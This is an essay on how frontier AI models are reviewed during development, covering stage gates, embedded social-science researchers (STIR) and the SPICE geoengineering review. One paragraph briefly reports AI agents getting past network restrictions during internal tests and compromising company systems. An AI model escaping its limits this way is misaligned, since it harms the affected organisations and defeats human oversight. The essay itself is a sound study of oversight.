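# Reviewing frontier AI models while they are being built: staged gates, embedded researchers and public participation

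## How a frontier model is built and when its release can still be changed

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A few companies build these models over many months, then decide whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to release them. The companies make most of the choices that shape a model's effects before that decision, and outsiders can rarely observe this work. Since 2019, developers, academics and governments have tried to involve other people earlier by holding formal reviews between stages of work, placing evaluators inside companies, and asking members of the public how a model should behave. Some of these ideas come from technology assessment, a decades-old field that studies the likely social effects of technologies.

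Whether such a review can change anything depends a great deal on when it happens.

### From data to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review published in February 2026, divides development into six overlapping stages: data collection, pretraining, post-training, system integration, deployment, and monitoring with updates. It estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

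Developers begin by gathering text, images and audio, much of it from the internet, and filtering out duplicates, private information and harmful material. Changes are about as easy at this stage as they will ever be, because developers don't have to redo any training. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares data filtering to inherently safe design in older industries, where engineers remove a hazard instead of putting a guard around it. But filters make mistakes and can degrade the data, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context. Early evidence suggests that filtering can keep a model from acquiring knowledge in complex scientific domains, but is less effective against simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

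Pretraining comes next, and *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes it as the most resource-intensive stage. The model works through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model with broad knowledge but little training in how to behave. Until the run starts, a company can still change the data, the design or the date. In late 2026, Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and safety work first, as Mathur (2026) reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading US companies.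 Once a run is under way, the company can stop it, but reliably removing a body of data means training again.

Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in its training. Checkpoints let developers return to an earlier state without starting over, and let testers examine a model before it is finished. But a test result applies only to the checkpoint tested, because further training can change the model's behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the company's report on its tests of the model, describes evaluating several checkpoints to assess both the release candidates and the trend during training. Some tests used a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which better shows what the model can do.

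Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on human preferences or, for tasks like mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is right. They usually alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. Developers can still change tone, refusals and many habits at this stage, for much less than the cost of another pretraining run. Knowledge is harder to change. A model can learn to refuse a question while keeping the ability to answer it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, so revising post-training late may mean redoing a good part of what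 makes the model valuable.

Developers then build a system around the model, with a chat interface, web access, other tools, and filters that block some inputs and outputs. They can change these parts without changing the weights, even after release, so this system is the natural place for a late fix.

A company's own staff often use a model well before its public release, a stage called internal deployment. According to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, this stage lasted roughly six months for GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff began using on 24 February 2026 and the company announced on 7 April. Internal models often have access to code, security controls and training infrastructure, and they receive little outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI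 Regulation*, add that internal choices shape the pace and direction of the systems the public gets later. A review that waits for public release therefore starts after the model is already in use inside the company.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, but some now exists. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before opening a model, Mythos Preview, to wide internal use. The review was meant to provide assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Anthropic later announced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models in AI research, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News, 2026). California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but Delaney and colleagues note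 that the law sets no minimum standard for the plan.

Harm can come even earlier. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents (models equipped to carry out tasks with tools) got past network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests between May and July 2026. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even a strict review of the release decision would have come too late to prevent this.

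The company tests the model throughout development and makes its final judgements once it has a candidate it would like to release. It can still train the model further, add safeguards, limit who gets access, or delay or withhold the release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed the release of models they had already paid to build. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of the company's head of safety systems. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work, after finding that the model could discover and exploit unknown software flaws on its own.

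How much a company can still change after releasing a model depends on how people get access to it. If they use the model through the company's servers, the company can restrict, retrain or withdraw it, and often keeps updating the system in response to use. Each update is also a small release decision. If the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

### Collingridge's dilemma

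In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known statement of this kind of problem. Early in a technology's life people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 the design and use of cars were easy to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. The harms are now easy to see, but changes are hard to make because so much else has come to depend on the car, which Collingridge called entrenchment.

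Waiting a little longer before launch won't reveal all of a model's effects, either. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life.

The same pattern applies to a frontier model over a shorter period. Before pretraining, plans are comparatively easy to change, but nobody knows quite what the model will be able to do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observes that capabilities are often discovered only after training, or even after deployment, which is why governments have used the amount of computing power in a training run as a rough proxy for risk. The parallel is imperfect because a company can replace a bad model within months, which nobody could do with the car, and filters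 are easier to add late than early. But tests before release reveal only part of what will happen once millions of people rely on a model, and these social consequences were Collingridge's concern.

Collingridge wanted to find ways of governing technology despite the dilemma, but people remember the dilemma better than this aim, as Stilgoe (2015) points out in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*. Collingridge's answer was to stop relying on prediction and to keep decisions correctable. He defined a decision as easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does only small damage that they can put right quickly and at little expense.

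Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, set out practical advice for keeping a technology open to change. The advice is to keep several technical options open and, where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, to prefer options with low fixed costs. It is also to be wary of long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, which Collingridge treated as marks of an inflexible technology. A frontier pretraining run has all four. A model that runs on the company's own servers, with an earlier version ready to replace it, is much more flexible by his criteria.

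Croy objects, with good reason, that correctability costs money, so somebody must decide how much to spend on it, and that requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out that kind of foresight. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew there would be anything to monitor. Croy answers that prediction comes in degrees, which seems right for AI models. Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, and it arranged the 24-hour review because of them. Anthropic was still far from knowing the model's social effects, but the signs were enough to justify a modest precaution.

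Competition makes it harder for developers to stay flexible. Croy grants that a developer racing to be first to market may reasonably choose a less flexible path. Collingridge thought this pressure was dangerous because it narrows the options and dulls people's critical faculties. Genus and Stirling fault Collingridge for never explaining how to identify the people a technology affects, or how those people could gain any influence over it.

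### Advice, gates and staged release

Even when a decision can still be corrected, someone must have the power to correct it. Accounts of AI releases often conflate advice, stage gates and staged release, which differ in who, if anyone, has that power.

Advice is a finding or recommendation that the decision-maker may ignore. Outside testing is often advice, even when the testers are eminent. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It used their results in its own risk assessment, and a company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final decision on how the model changed the company's published risk analysis. Persuasion is sometimes enough, but Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count warning, auditing or recommending as control. They hold that control requires identifiable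 people who can prevent or interrupt an action while doing so still changes the outcome.

A stage gate is a review that a project must pass, on criteria set beforehand, before its next stage begins. Work stops at a gate until someone approves it, whereas advice stops work only if the people in charge accept it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model can advance from one to the next. The company runs these gates itself, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decisions. Belfield sketches a public version, which he calls release gate regulation, in which a regulator could decline to authorise a high-risk model until the company had run more tests, added safeguards or trained it further. He suggests that regulators might eventually approve some training runs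 in advance as well.

Gates differ in how hard they are to pass. Ziosi and colleagues find that some developers' capability thresholds lead to outcomes such as "do not release" or "stop development", while others trigger extra safeguards and let work continue. A company can also hold a model back when no gate requires it to. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, although it states that its safety framework, the policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, did not require this.

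A staged release makes a model available in steps, by size, user group or capability, with time to observe between them. It begins after the decision to publish, so by itself it determines only how quickly the model is released and to whom. Each step has a gate before it if somebody has the authority to halt the release between steps and has said in advance what would make them do so. Of the three arrangements, staged release is the closest to what Collingridge recommended, because early users can expose mistakes while few people depend on the model. That advantage largely disappears if the first step publishes the weights online.

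### Five questions for every case

One release can involve all three arrangements, so the name a company gives its review settles little. Five questions allow a comparison between cases as different as a climate experiment, an openly built language model and a commercial chatbot:

- When did the review happen? Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which training environments to filter and which incidents to class as minor. A reviewer who arrives at the end inherits all of them.
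- Who took part? It matters who chose the reviewers, who paid them, and whether the people likely to feel the effects were among them.
- What could they see? Access can mean a few days with a nearly finished product, or it can extend to checkpoints, versions without safeguards and the company's internal records.
- Who could stop or change the release? The reviewers may have held that power, or they may have reported to someone who did.
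- What did change? The answer might be the data, the model's behaviour, the safeguards, the audience, the date, or nothing.

The last question is the hardest to answer from outside. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and they would rather count decisions that changed after a challenge than outright stops. A delay that follows a review may still have had a commercial or technical cause, and often the only account available is the company's own. An unchanged release is also ambiguous, because the reviewers may have looked properly and found nothing that called for a change.

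## Social scientists working inside laboratories

Technology assessment began as advice to legislators. The US Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and committees asked it about topics such as energy, genetic engineering and missile defence. Its staff consulted experts and interested groups, then wrote reports that set out policy options without recommending one. The office had produced about 750 reports by the time Congress withdrew its funding in 1995. Its reports could inform laws and budgets, but the office had no direct way to reach the engineers designing the technology, who might already have settled the design.

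From the 1980s, researchers in Europe and then the United States looked for ways to assess a technology while its designers could still change it.

### Assessment during development

Constructive technology assessment, which was developed in the Netherlands, makes assessment part of the design process. Johan Schot and Arie Rip gave the standard account in 1997. *Mapping the Integrative Field* (Fisher, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2015) quotes their aim as "better technology in a better society". Schot and Rip wanted users, regulators and citizens' groups to take part early, and designers to use their views on likely effects while the design was still changing. A government can encourage this by setting a standard that no existing product meets, so companies have to develop one. It can also protect a small trial, say of electric vehicles, in which makers and users learn from each other before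 the product has to compete on the market. Somebody can also organise regular meetings between developers and the people a technology will affect.

Participatory technology assessment gives part of the work to people with no professional stake in the technology. In a consensus conference, a format the Danish Board of Technology developed in the late 1980s, about fifteen lay citizens study a subject over two weekends and decide which questions matter to them. They then question experts in public, write a joint report, and present it to politicians and the press. This gives citizens more control over the questions and conclusions than most public consultations do, but parliament is still free to ignore the report.

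In 2002 David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz, two American scholars of science policy, proposed real-time technology assessment. They wanted social research to run alongside a scientific programme from its start, and they divided the work into four activities:

- Analogical case studies: researchers study how society responded to comparable technologies in the past, to learn what kinds of problem to expect.
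- Research programme mapping: they track who is doing which research, with whose money and for what purpose.
- Communication and early warning: they follow what scientists, the media and the public say about the technology, so that concerns reach the laboratory early.
- Technology assessment and choice: they work through possible effects with scientists and members of the public, and study whether this changes the decisions that scientists make.

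Governments were already paying for social research on new science. The Human Genome Project had a programme on ethical, legal and social implications, but Fisher and colleagues describe its studies as running parallel to the laboratory work. A 2003 US law went further by requiring the national nanotechnology programme to integrate research on societal, ethical and environmental concerns with its technical research. Someone then had to work out how to do this in everyday laboratory work.

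### The STIR protocol

In a 33-month study, Erik Fisher, later of Arizona State University, watched how engineers in a nanoscale engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado made research decisions. In 2006 he spent 12 weeks discussing those decisions closely with three graduate engineers. In *STIR*, a report to the US National Science Foundation, Fisher and Guston (2012) call the results preliminary evidence that such work can make a laboratory more sensitive to its possible social effects without compromising the research.

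Few social scientists can spend three years in one laboratory, so Fisher developed a shorter version, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR). He recruited ten doctoral students from nine universities to see whether the results would hold elsewhere. Each student worked in two laboratories that did similar research in different places, usually different countries.

A STIR study normally lasts 12 weeks. The embedded researcher interviews each participant about the social side of their work at the beginning, and asks the same questions again at the end. In between they meet about once a week to discuss a real decision. Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, set out the four parts of each discussion:

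- Opportunity: a decision that the participant has to make in the near future.
- Considerations: the factors that bear on the decision.
- Alternatives: the different ways of dealing with it.
- Outcomes: the alternative or alternatives the participant will most probably choose, and what could follow.

The researcher and the participant can go through these parts several times in one session. The researcher asks questions but should not supply values or suggestions, and at the end the participant checks the researcher's interpretation. Unlike an embedded evaluator at an AI company, a STIR researcher does not test a product or judge its safety.

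The method depends on repetition. Fisher and Guston found that, over the weeks, participants tended to name more considerations, including environmental and public ones, and began to see alternatives they had overlooked or thought impractical. Occasionally the two effects combined to change a participant's decision.

### Midstream modulation

STIR researchers describe these changes as "midstream modulation". The midstream is research and development, which comes after "upstream" funding decisions and before the "downstream" use and regulation of a technology. Modulation means gradual steering through many small decisions. *Socio-technical Integration Research* (2013) presents the framework as a way to relate changes in research to changes in researchers' awareness of the context of their work.

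The framework has three levels. In de facto modulation, social factors, such as a collaborator's priorities or an unspoken assumption about the public, influence the research without the researcher recognising it. In reflexive modulation, the researcher notices this influence and thinks about it. In deliberate modulation, the researcher does something differently as a result. Awareness is necessary for deliberate change in this theory, but doesn't guarantee it.

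In Yaddanapudi and colleagues' study, conducted within a large German research project on COVID-19, one participant went through all three levels. In the first week, the participant saw talking to the public as time lost from the laboratory. By the second week, the participant said such conversations could help people trust the results. In week 12, after some encouraging comments from the public, the participant promised to present the work at the institute's open science day. Yaddanapudi and colleagues count this as deliberate modulation, although it was only a promise. The encouraging comments may have contributed as much to the change as the weekly discussions.

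### Changes in laboratory practice

STIR researchers have worked in over 30 university and company laboratories in a dozen countries, by the project's own count. Many of the changes they report began with how people talked about their work. Scientists often said at first that they didn't make decisions. The director of a genetics laboratory said this to Shannon Conley, a doctoral student in political science. Later, one of her participants finished an exercise with the words "I guess this really is a decision!" This change matters because people who see no decision in their work are unlikely to look for alternatives.

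The disposal of nanomaterials in an environmental engineering laboratory is a more concrete case. Bastien Miorin, a master's student, discussed the laboratory's practice with one of its researchers, who called the conversation a waste of time and dismissed the idea that the public might be concerned. Soon afterwards the researcher stopped throwing nanomaterials into the municipal waste and called a laboratory meeting to decide whether the group should treat them as hazardous waste. The group couldn't settle the question, but the researcher came to think that such conversations had some value because they could bring up policy problems that nobody would notice without knowing a laboratory's daily work.

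Other changes were smaller, or had little to do with society. Several people in one laboratory started wearing their lab coats again after Daan Schuurbiers, another of the doctoral students, asked critical questions about safety during a presentation. Paul Ellwood, who came from management studies, worked with a researcher who was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. After finding nothing in the wet part of the washing cycle, the researcher switched to the dry part, an idea that had come up in an earlier protocol session, and learned much more. This helped the experiment, but it provides little evidence of whether STIR makes research more responsive to the public.

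*What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) describes two of these laboratory studies, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States. A year and a half after the second study, the laboratory's director observed that some changes had lasted and others had not. He thought a change lasted only if it was related to what motivated the student's own research. If he was right, STIR will work best where the social concern already aligns with the research goal.

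Timing seems to matter too. A STIR study inside the Silver Santé Study, a clinical trial, produced relatively few changes, and the embedded researcher suggested that this was partly because the trial was already under way. Any departure from its written plan could have biased the results. The same could apply to a pretraining run that has already begun.

### An industrial laboratory

Most research and development in Europe and the United States happens in companies, where secrecy and commercial goals might leave less room for such discussions. *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2012) describes a trial of the method at DSM, a Dutch health, nutrition and materials company with more than 22,000 employees. Steven Flipse worked with five researchers who were developing a microbial process to replace a petrochemical one. Between October 2009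 and early 2010, he held ten weekly discussions with each of them and interviewed them before and after, recording about 60 hours in total. He signed a confidentiality agreement. He also added economic questions to the protocol, because its technical and social questions were not enough for decisions in a company.

The project's lead geneticist had wanted to present the work at a scientific conference, but the business department had stopped him. In one of the weekly discussions, he talked through the company's reasons and decided to lobby to present the following year. Instead of appealing to the interests of science, as he had before, he argued that the company needed to convince the market that its process was greener than a rival one. By January he had permission to speak.

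Flipse and colleagues treat this as deliberate modulation. But Flipse had also discussed the matter with the executives and the team leader, so the permission can't be credited to the geneticist's reflection alone. It is also hard to say how much society gained, since the geneticist had mainly learned which arguments his managers would accept.

The researchers judged that all five participants became more aware of the social and ethical aspects of their work. Four of the five had seen the discussions as an extra beforehand, and afterwards all five considered them part of the job. The published interviews suggest that the gain in awareness was rather modest. Before the study, Flipse asked the geneticist whether he had been confronted with ethical issues in the past year, and he said no. Afterwards Flipse asked him to think of some ethical, social and legal aspects of his work, which is an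 easier question, and he mentioned genetic modification. The researcher in charge of purifying the product talked about its environmental benefits both times. The quality controller still said at the end that he hadn't encountered many ethical matters, though he now mentioned ecological ones.

The design makes it hard to know what caused even these changes. Flipse led the discussions and helped judge whether they had worked. Most of the evidence is what participants told him, and after months of weekly meetings they probably had a good idea of what he hoped to hear. DSM assigned the five participants, who could decline. The study had no comparison group that did the two interviews without the discussions in between.

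The doctoral students' paired studies don't solve this problem, because both laboratories in each pair had an embedded researcher. The studies can show how STIR works in different settings, but not what would have happened without it. An observed change, like the one in nanomaterial disposal, is better evidence than an interview answer, but it could also have had other causes. The project's own leaders wrote the summary of these results, in a report to its funder.

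Yaddanapudi and colleagues acknowledge similar limits in their much newer study. They had only four participants after a fifth left for lack of time, and they couldn't measure what happened after the 12 weeks. They found it difficult to separate the effects of STIR from ordinary professional development. They also warn that an embedded researcher may direct questions towards places where reflection seems likely. The evidence so far supports the claim that STIR can accompany useful changes in a laboratory, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often STIR causes them.

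### A hypothetical example from AI development

Yaddanapudi and colleagues write that researchers have applied STIR in fields from nanotechnology to artificial intelligence, but they give no examples from AI. None of the laboratories described above built frontier models. The following example therefore only illustrates how the protocol might work at an AI company.

Suppose an engineer has to set the strictness of a filter that removes biological text from the training data because some of it could help a person make a weapon. The opportunity is the choice of a setting before pretraining begins in a few weeks. When the embedded researcher asks about considerations, the engineer lists how much text the filter would remove, the model's likely score on biology tests, and the deadline. The researcher then asks who else the choice could affect. The engineer thinks of medical students and of doctors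 without access to expensive journals, then wonders who decided which passages counted as dangerous when the company built the filter.

The alternatives might at first be a strict filter and a loose one. After another round, the engineer adds the options of having a specialist check doubtful passages and training two small models, one with those passages and one without. The possible outcomes are that a strict filter might leave the model poor at answering questions about infectious diseases, while a loose one might leave it with dangerous knowledge. Either outcome would be hard to reverse after pretraining.

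In this example, modulation is de facto at first, because the deadline and the test scores largely determine the setting. It becomes reflexive when the engineer notices that the deadline has been ruling out a specialist's check, and deliberate if the engineer then asks for the check or for the two small models.

The conversation would have to happen early. Mythos Preview was announced six weeks after its first internal use, which is half the length of a STIR study. A researcher who arrived when internal use began would still have been getting to know the team when the company made its release decision. Even with an early start, the engineer may have no authority to postpone the training run.

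### Wynne's objection

Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, admired STIR but doubted that reflection in the laboratory would be enough. In *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa* (2011), a commentary on Schuurbiers's two studies, he points out that funders, industrial sponsors and users shape research before it reaches the laboratory by influencing which projects get money, what results people expect and which uses they have in mind. He argues that more reflective laboratory staff may not be able to change where innovation leads unless these organisations also examine their assumptions.

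Wynne takes up Schuurbiers's distinction between first-order and second-order learning. First-order learning is limited to questions within the work, such as which of two experiments should have priority. Second-order learning is about the values and outside pressures behind the work, and might include asking whether tight experimental control should always matter more than realistic conditions. Wynne warns that without second-order questions, discussions in the laboratory may reinforce commercial purposes that everyone takes for granted. The geneticist at DSM moved partway toward second-order learning when he noticed that the company's secrecy conflicted with its talk of open innovation, but he ended up fitting his case to its business strategy.

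Wynne uses the British dispute over genetically modified crops to show what can happen outside the laboratory. Opponents campaigned for years, and some destroyed field trials. In 2004 a panel convened by the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, the main public funder of crop research, acknowledged that the council had to take public concerns into account and give more priority to crops without inserted genes. A funding initiative in 2007 began to put this into practice. Wynne also credits the social scientists who interpreted the public's concerns and the scientists on the council's committees who chose to respond. The council's new priorities changed which questions laboratory scientists studied and which experiments they did, a larger change than any credited to STIR.

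One reply is that laboratory researchers can tell institutions things they wouldn't otherwise know. The researcher who had thrown nanomaterials into the municipal waste made this argument after his group failed to settle how to classify them. STIR's organisers also brought nine laboratory scientists and engineers to a workshop in Washington to present alongside the social scientists who had worked with them. Yaddanapudi and colleagues add that research on science and policy has concentrated on institutions and paid too little attention to individual scientists. They see STIR as a complement to institutional reform, and Wynne's objection does little to weaken that modest claim.

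Wynne's own answer was to extend the method from a laboratory to the organisations it depends on. Researchers would identify these organisations and ask the most important of them to go through a similar exercise. He expected some to refuse and wanted researchers to document the refusals. Later proposals for adapting STIR also reach beyond the individual laboratory. They include workshops for people from several organisations, and brokers who work across companies, universities and public bodies.

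These proposals address who takes part in the reflection, but they don't change who has authority. At a frontier AI company, the engineer in the example could raise a concern with a manager, and a broker could raise it with an investor, but the manager or investor could still refuse to act on it. A research council has more direct influence because it can withhold the next part of a grant until the project passes a stage gate.

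## The stage gate that held back a climate experiment

Britain's research councils used this power in 2011 on the Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) project. SPICE ran from 2010 to 2013 with money from three public funders, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Its researchers wanted to know whether particles in the stratosphere could cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body*, Macnaghten (2023) describes three lines of work. One group looked for a suitable particle, another modelled how particles would affect rainfall and the ozone layer, and a third studied how to get them into the stratosphere.

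The third group's idea was a pipe 20 kilometres long, held up by a giant helium balloon. Most of this work took place at desks and on computers, but the group also proposed an outdoor trial with a balloon one kilometre up. A pump would send a few dozen litres of water up a hose and release it as a mist, which would evaporate before it reached the ground. According to *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013), the main aim was to see how the hose and balloon moved in different winds.

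The trial had passed ethical review, and scientists and outside observers agreed that it carried little physical risk. But the researchers called it the first field test of a geoengineering technology in the UK. Geoengineering means deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate, and there were no agreed international rules for it. The funders therefore had to decide whether to allow a low-risk spray of water that might also be a first step towards much larger interventions.

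### The gate and its five criteria

The research councils withheld the trial's funding until the team had gone through a stage gate. In June 2011 a panel chaired by Macnaghten, a social scientist, met to assess the team's evidence against five criteria, but the funders kept control of the money. The panel's members were an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and someone from civil society. *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering. A Step Back to Technology Assessment* (Stelzer, 2020) identifies the civil society member as an adviser to an environmental organisation.

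The criteria and the panel's findings were:

- Safety: the team had to identify the main risks, manage them and show that they were acceptable. It submitted a risk assessment, and the panel found the criterion met.
- Legal compliance: the trial had to comply with the relevant regulations. The panel found this criterion met too.
- Clear communication: the team had to explain the nature and purpose of SPICE well enough to support a balanced discussion. The panel wanted a revised communications plan that also covered people living near the site.
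- Future uses and impacts: the team had to describe where the technology might lead and have a way of reviewing this as new information emerged. The panel asked for a "living document" on the risks, ethics and social aspects of SPICE and of reflecting sunlight more generally.
- Public and stakeholder views: the team needed a way to understand what the public and interested groups thought about those uses and impacts. The panel accepted the work with the public but told the team to consult interested groups as well.

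Macnaghten lists the last three criteria as "passed pending", which sounds milder than Stelzer's statement that the panel required more. In both accounts, the team had more to do before it could fly the balloon.

A conventional review would have covered the two criteria that SPICE met outright. The other three were more unusual but mostly required the team to have a process. The fifth criterion, for example, called for "mechanisms" to understand people's views but didn't specify what should happen if people objected.

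None of the five criteria covered whether the trial was worth doing. David Keith, a prominent geoengineering researcher, thought it wasn't. In a BBC interview quoted by Stilgoe, he said that getting material into the stratosphere was already cheap, and that the real problems were who would control the technology and what it would do to the environment. He therefore considered a test of cheaper delivery a misguided way to begin.

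### How a public dialogue fed into the decision

Pidgeon and colleagues ran their dialogue specifically to inform the panel, whereas critics of public consultation often complain that the results don't feed into any decision. The researchers were working on a parallel geoengineering project, which two of the SPICE funders also supported.

The dialogue involved 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham. Recruiters approached them in public places and invited them to discuss responses to climate change, without mentioning geoengineering. Each city's group met for a day and a half. On the first day, participants discussed climate change and learned about four kinds of geoengineering. They then went home and told a friend or relative what they had learned. On the second day, the researchers told them about the SPICE trial, and participants put their own questions to an engineer from the project.

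Some people asked practical questions about danger to aircraft and whether the gas in the balloon could catch fire, as the airship Hindenburg's had in 1937. Others asked how much researchers could learn about a 20-kilometre pipe from a one-kilometre hose, or who would govern the technology if anyone used it. One participant thought the researchers should find out whether the particles worked before spending money on how to deliver them, which was similar to Keith's complaint.

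Almost all participants were willing to let the trial proceed if it was safe and the team was open about it, but very few were comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere. Pidgeon and colleagues call this "reluctant acceptance" and warn against reading it as support for geoengineering. They think the dialogue helped the panel more by raising concerns to pass on to the team than by endorsing the trial. The requests for local communication and for the living document both drew on those concerns. This is a fairly concrete effect for a public consultation, although the account comes from the people who ran it.

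The participants' answers also depended on what they were discussing. They were broadly negative about the technology at the end of the first day, but more open to a strictly limited engineering test on the second. Macnaghten describes deeper unease in seven other discussion groups, which examined the assumptions behind the technology. People in these groups doubted that anyone could know the technology's effects without trying it at full scale, and feared a form of politics with no room for dissent. Public consultation for a stage gate is therefore likely to draw milder answers if it covers only the next small test.

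### The postponement and the cancellation

The scientists announced the trial in September 2011, but EPSRC postponed it as a direct result of the stage gate. The team still had work to do on three of the panel's criteria.

As opposition grew outside the project, more than 50 civil society organisations signed a petition to cancel it. International groups wrote in an open letter to the minister responsible for climate policy that the trial would distract from cutting emissions and suggest that Britain was "not negotiating in good faith". Stelzer attributes the petition to the increased public participation. Pidgeon and colleagues describe the criticism as a quick reaction to the proposal itself. This seems more likely because the groups objected to the technology and the message it sent.

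One of the scientists involved was a co-author of a patent application for technology similar to the project's. Stelzer dates the trial's cancellation to May 2012, and Pidgeon and colleagues date it to June. They name the patent application as the main reason, while Stilgoe writes that the researchers called off the trial because of their own concerns about intellectual property and the governance of geoengineering. The rest of SPICE continued.

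The gate therefore delayed the trial, and the researchers cancelled it. None of the five criteria mentioned patents or ownership. Several participants in the dialogue had said unprompted that they were suspicious of commercial interests and had asked for some form of public oversight, but patents had hardly come up.

The gate may still have contributed to the cancellation. If the funders had released the money on the original schedule, the balloon could have flown months before the patent ended the trial. As part of the process, the researchers were also asked to think about governance, which they later gave as one of their reasons for cancelling. One SPICE scientist told Stilgoe that the project had been challenged to look far ahead and think about lock-in, the risk of becoming stuck with a technology. We can't tell how much the researchers would have worried about this without the gate.

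Stelzer sees the case as a setback for research and says it slowed later field tests. When he wrote in early 2020, Keith's proposed balloon experiment, SCoPEx, was still only planned. It would have released about 100 grams of calcium carbonate at 20 kilometres. Stelzer argues for a return to expert assessment, because the groups in a participatory review may not agree on what the problem is, and the powerful ones can shape its terms. These are real difficulties, but SPICE is a poor example of them, because the ordinary citizens in the dialogue accepted the trial and some of its sharpest critics were climate scientists.

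### Four dimensions of responsible innovation

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) developed a framework for what they call responsible innovation, partly through their work with SPICE. The framework has four dimensions. Anticipation means considering a project's possible effects, including unintended ones. Reflexivity means examining the assumptions and commitments built into the work. Inclusion means deliberating with users, interested groups and the wider public. Responsiveness means answering outside questions and being able to change course as a result.

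Macnaghten links these dimensions to the gate's criteria: reflexivity to clear communication, anticipation and responsiveness to future uses, and inclusion to public and stakeholder views. He links none of them to safety or legal compliance. SPICE had thus satisfied the panel on the conventional criteria but still had work to do on all the criteria that the framework added.

The social scientists in the laboratories described earlier also encouraged reflexivity, and they sometimes achieved a little responsiveness. The research councils could ask for more because the team needed their money. Stilgoe and colleagues designed the framework for the councils and the scientists they support, though they argue that it applies more widely. Its questions probably do, but the councils' financial control is harder to reproduce at a company that pays for its own research. Managers there can complete the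 same exercises and then proceed as planned.

### Decisions outside the gate

A common objection to stage gates is that they reduce governance to a few formal decision points, so people prepare carefully for reviews but pay much less attention to the choices made before and between them. The SPICE gate came after the councils had decided to fund research on delivering particles, and the patent application fell outside its criteria. Macnaghten's first lesson for the councils is about timing. He adds that it is hard to govern research separately from a technology's eventual use, and that talk of thresholds and physical risk can mislead.

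Some scientists wanted clearer thresholds after SPICE. Keith and the lawyer Edward Parson proposed banning experiments above one size and allowing them below another. The climate scientist Alan Robock suggested extra scrutiny for outdoor experiments only. Such rules are easy to administer, which is also the appeal of the capability thresholds that AI developers later adopted. But Stilgoe points out that everyone already agreed SPICE was physically benign. A size limit would have allowed it without any discussion of the questions that made it controversial.

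Another weakness of an outdoor threshold is that indoor work can matter just as much. Stilgoe gives the example of Ken Caldeira, a leading researcher who set out to show with computer models that geoengineering was a bad idea and was surprised when it seemed to work well in them. Results like his have informed the wider debate, but an outdoor gate would not cover them. Gates may also be easiest to apply to work that the public can see. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* reports that publicly visible experiments have met strong opposition, and some have been cancelled, while similar efforts advance in less visible settings.

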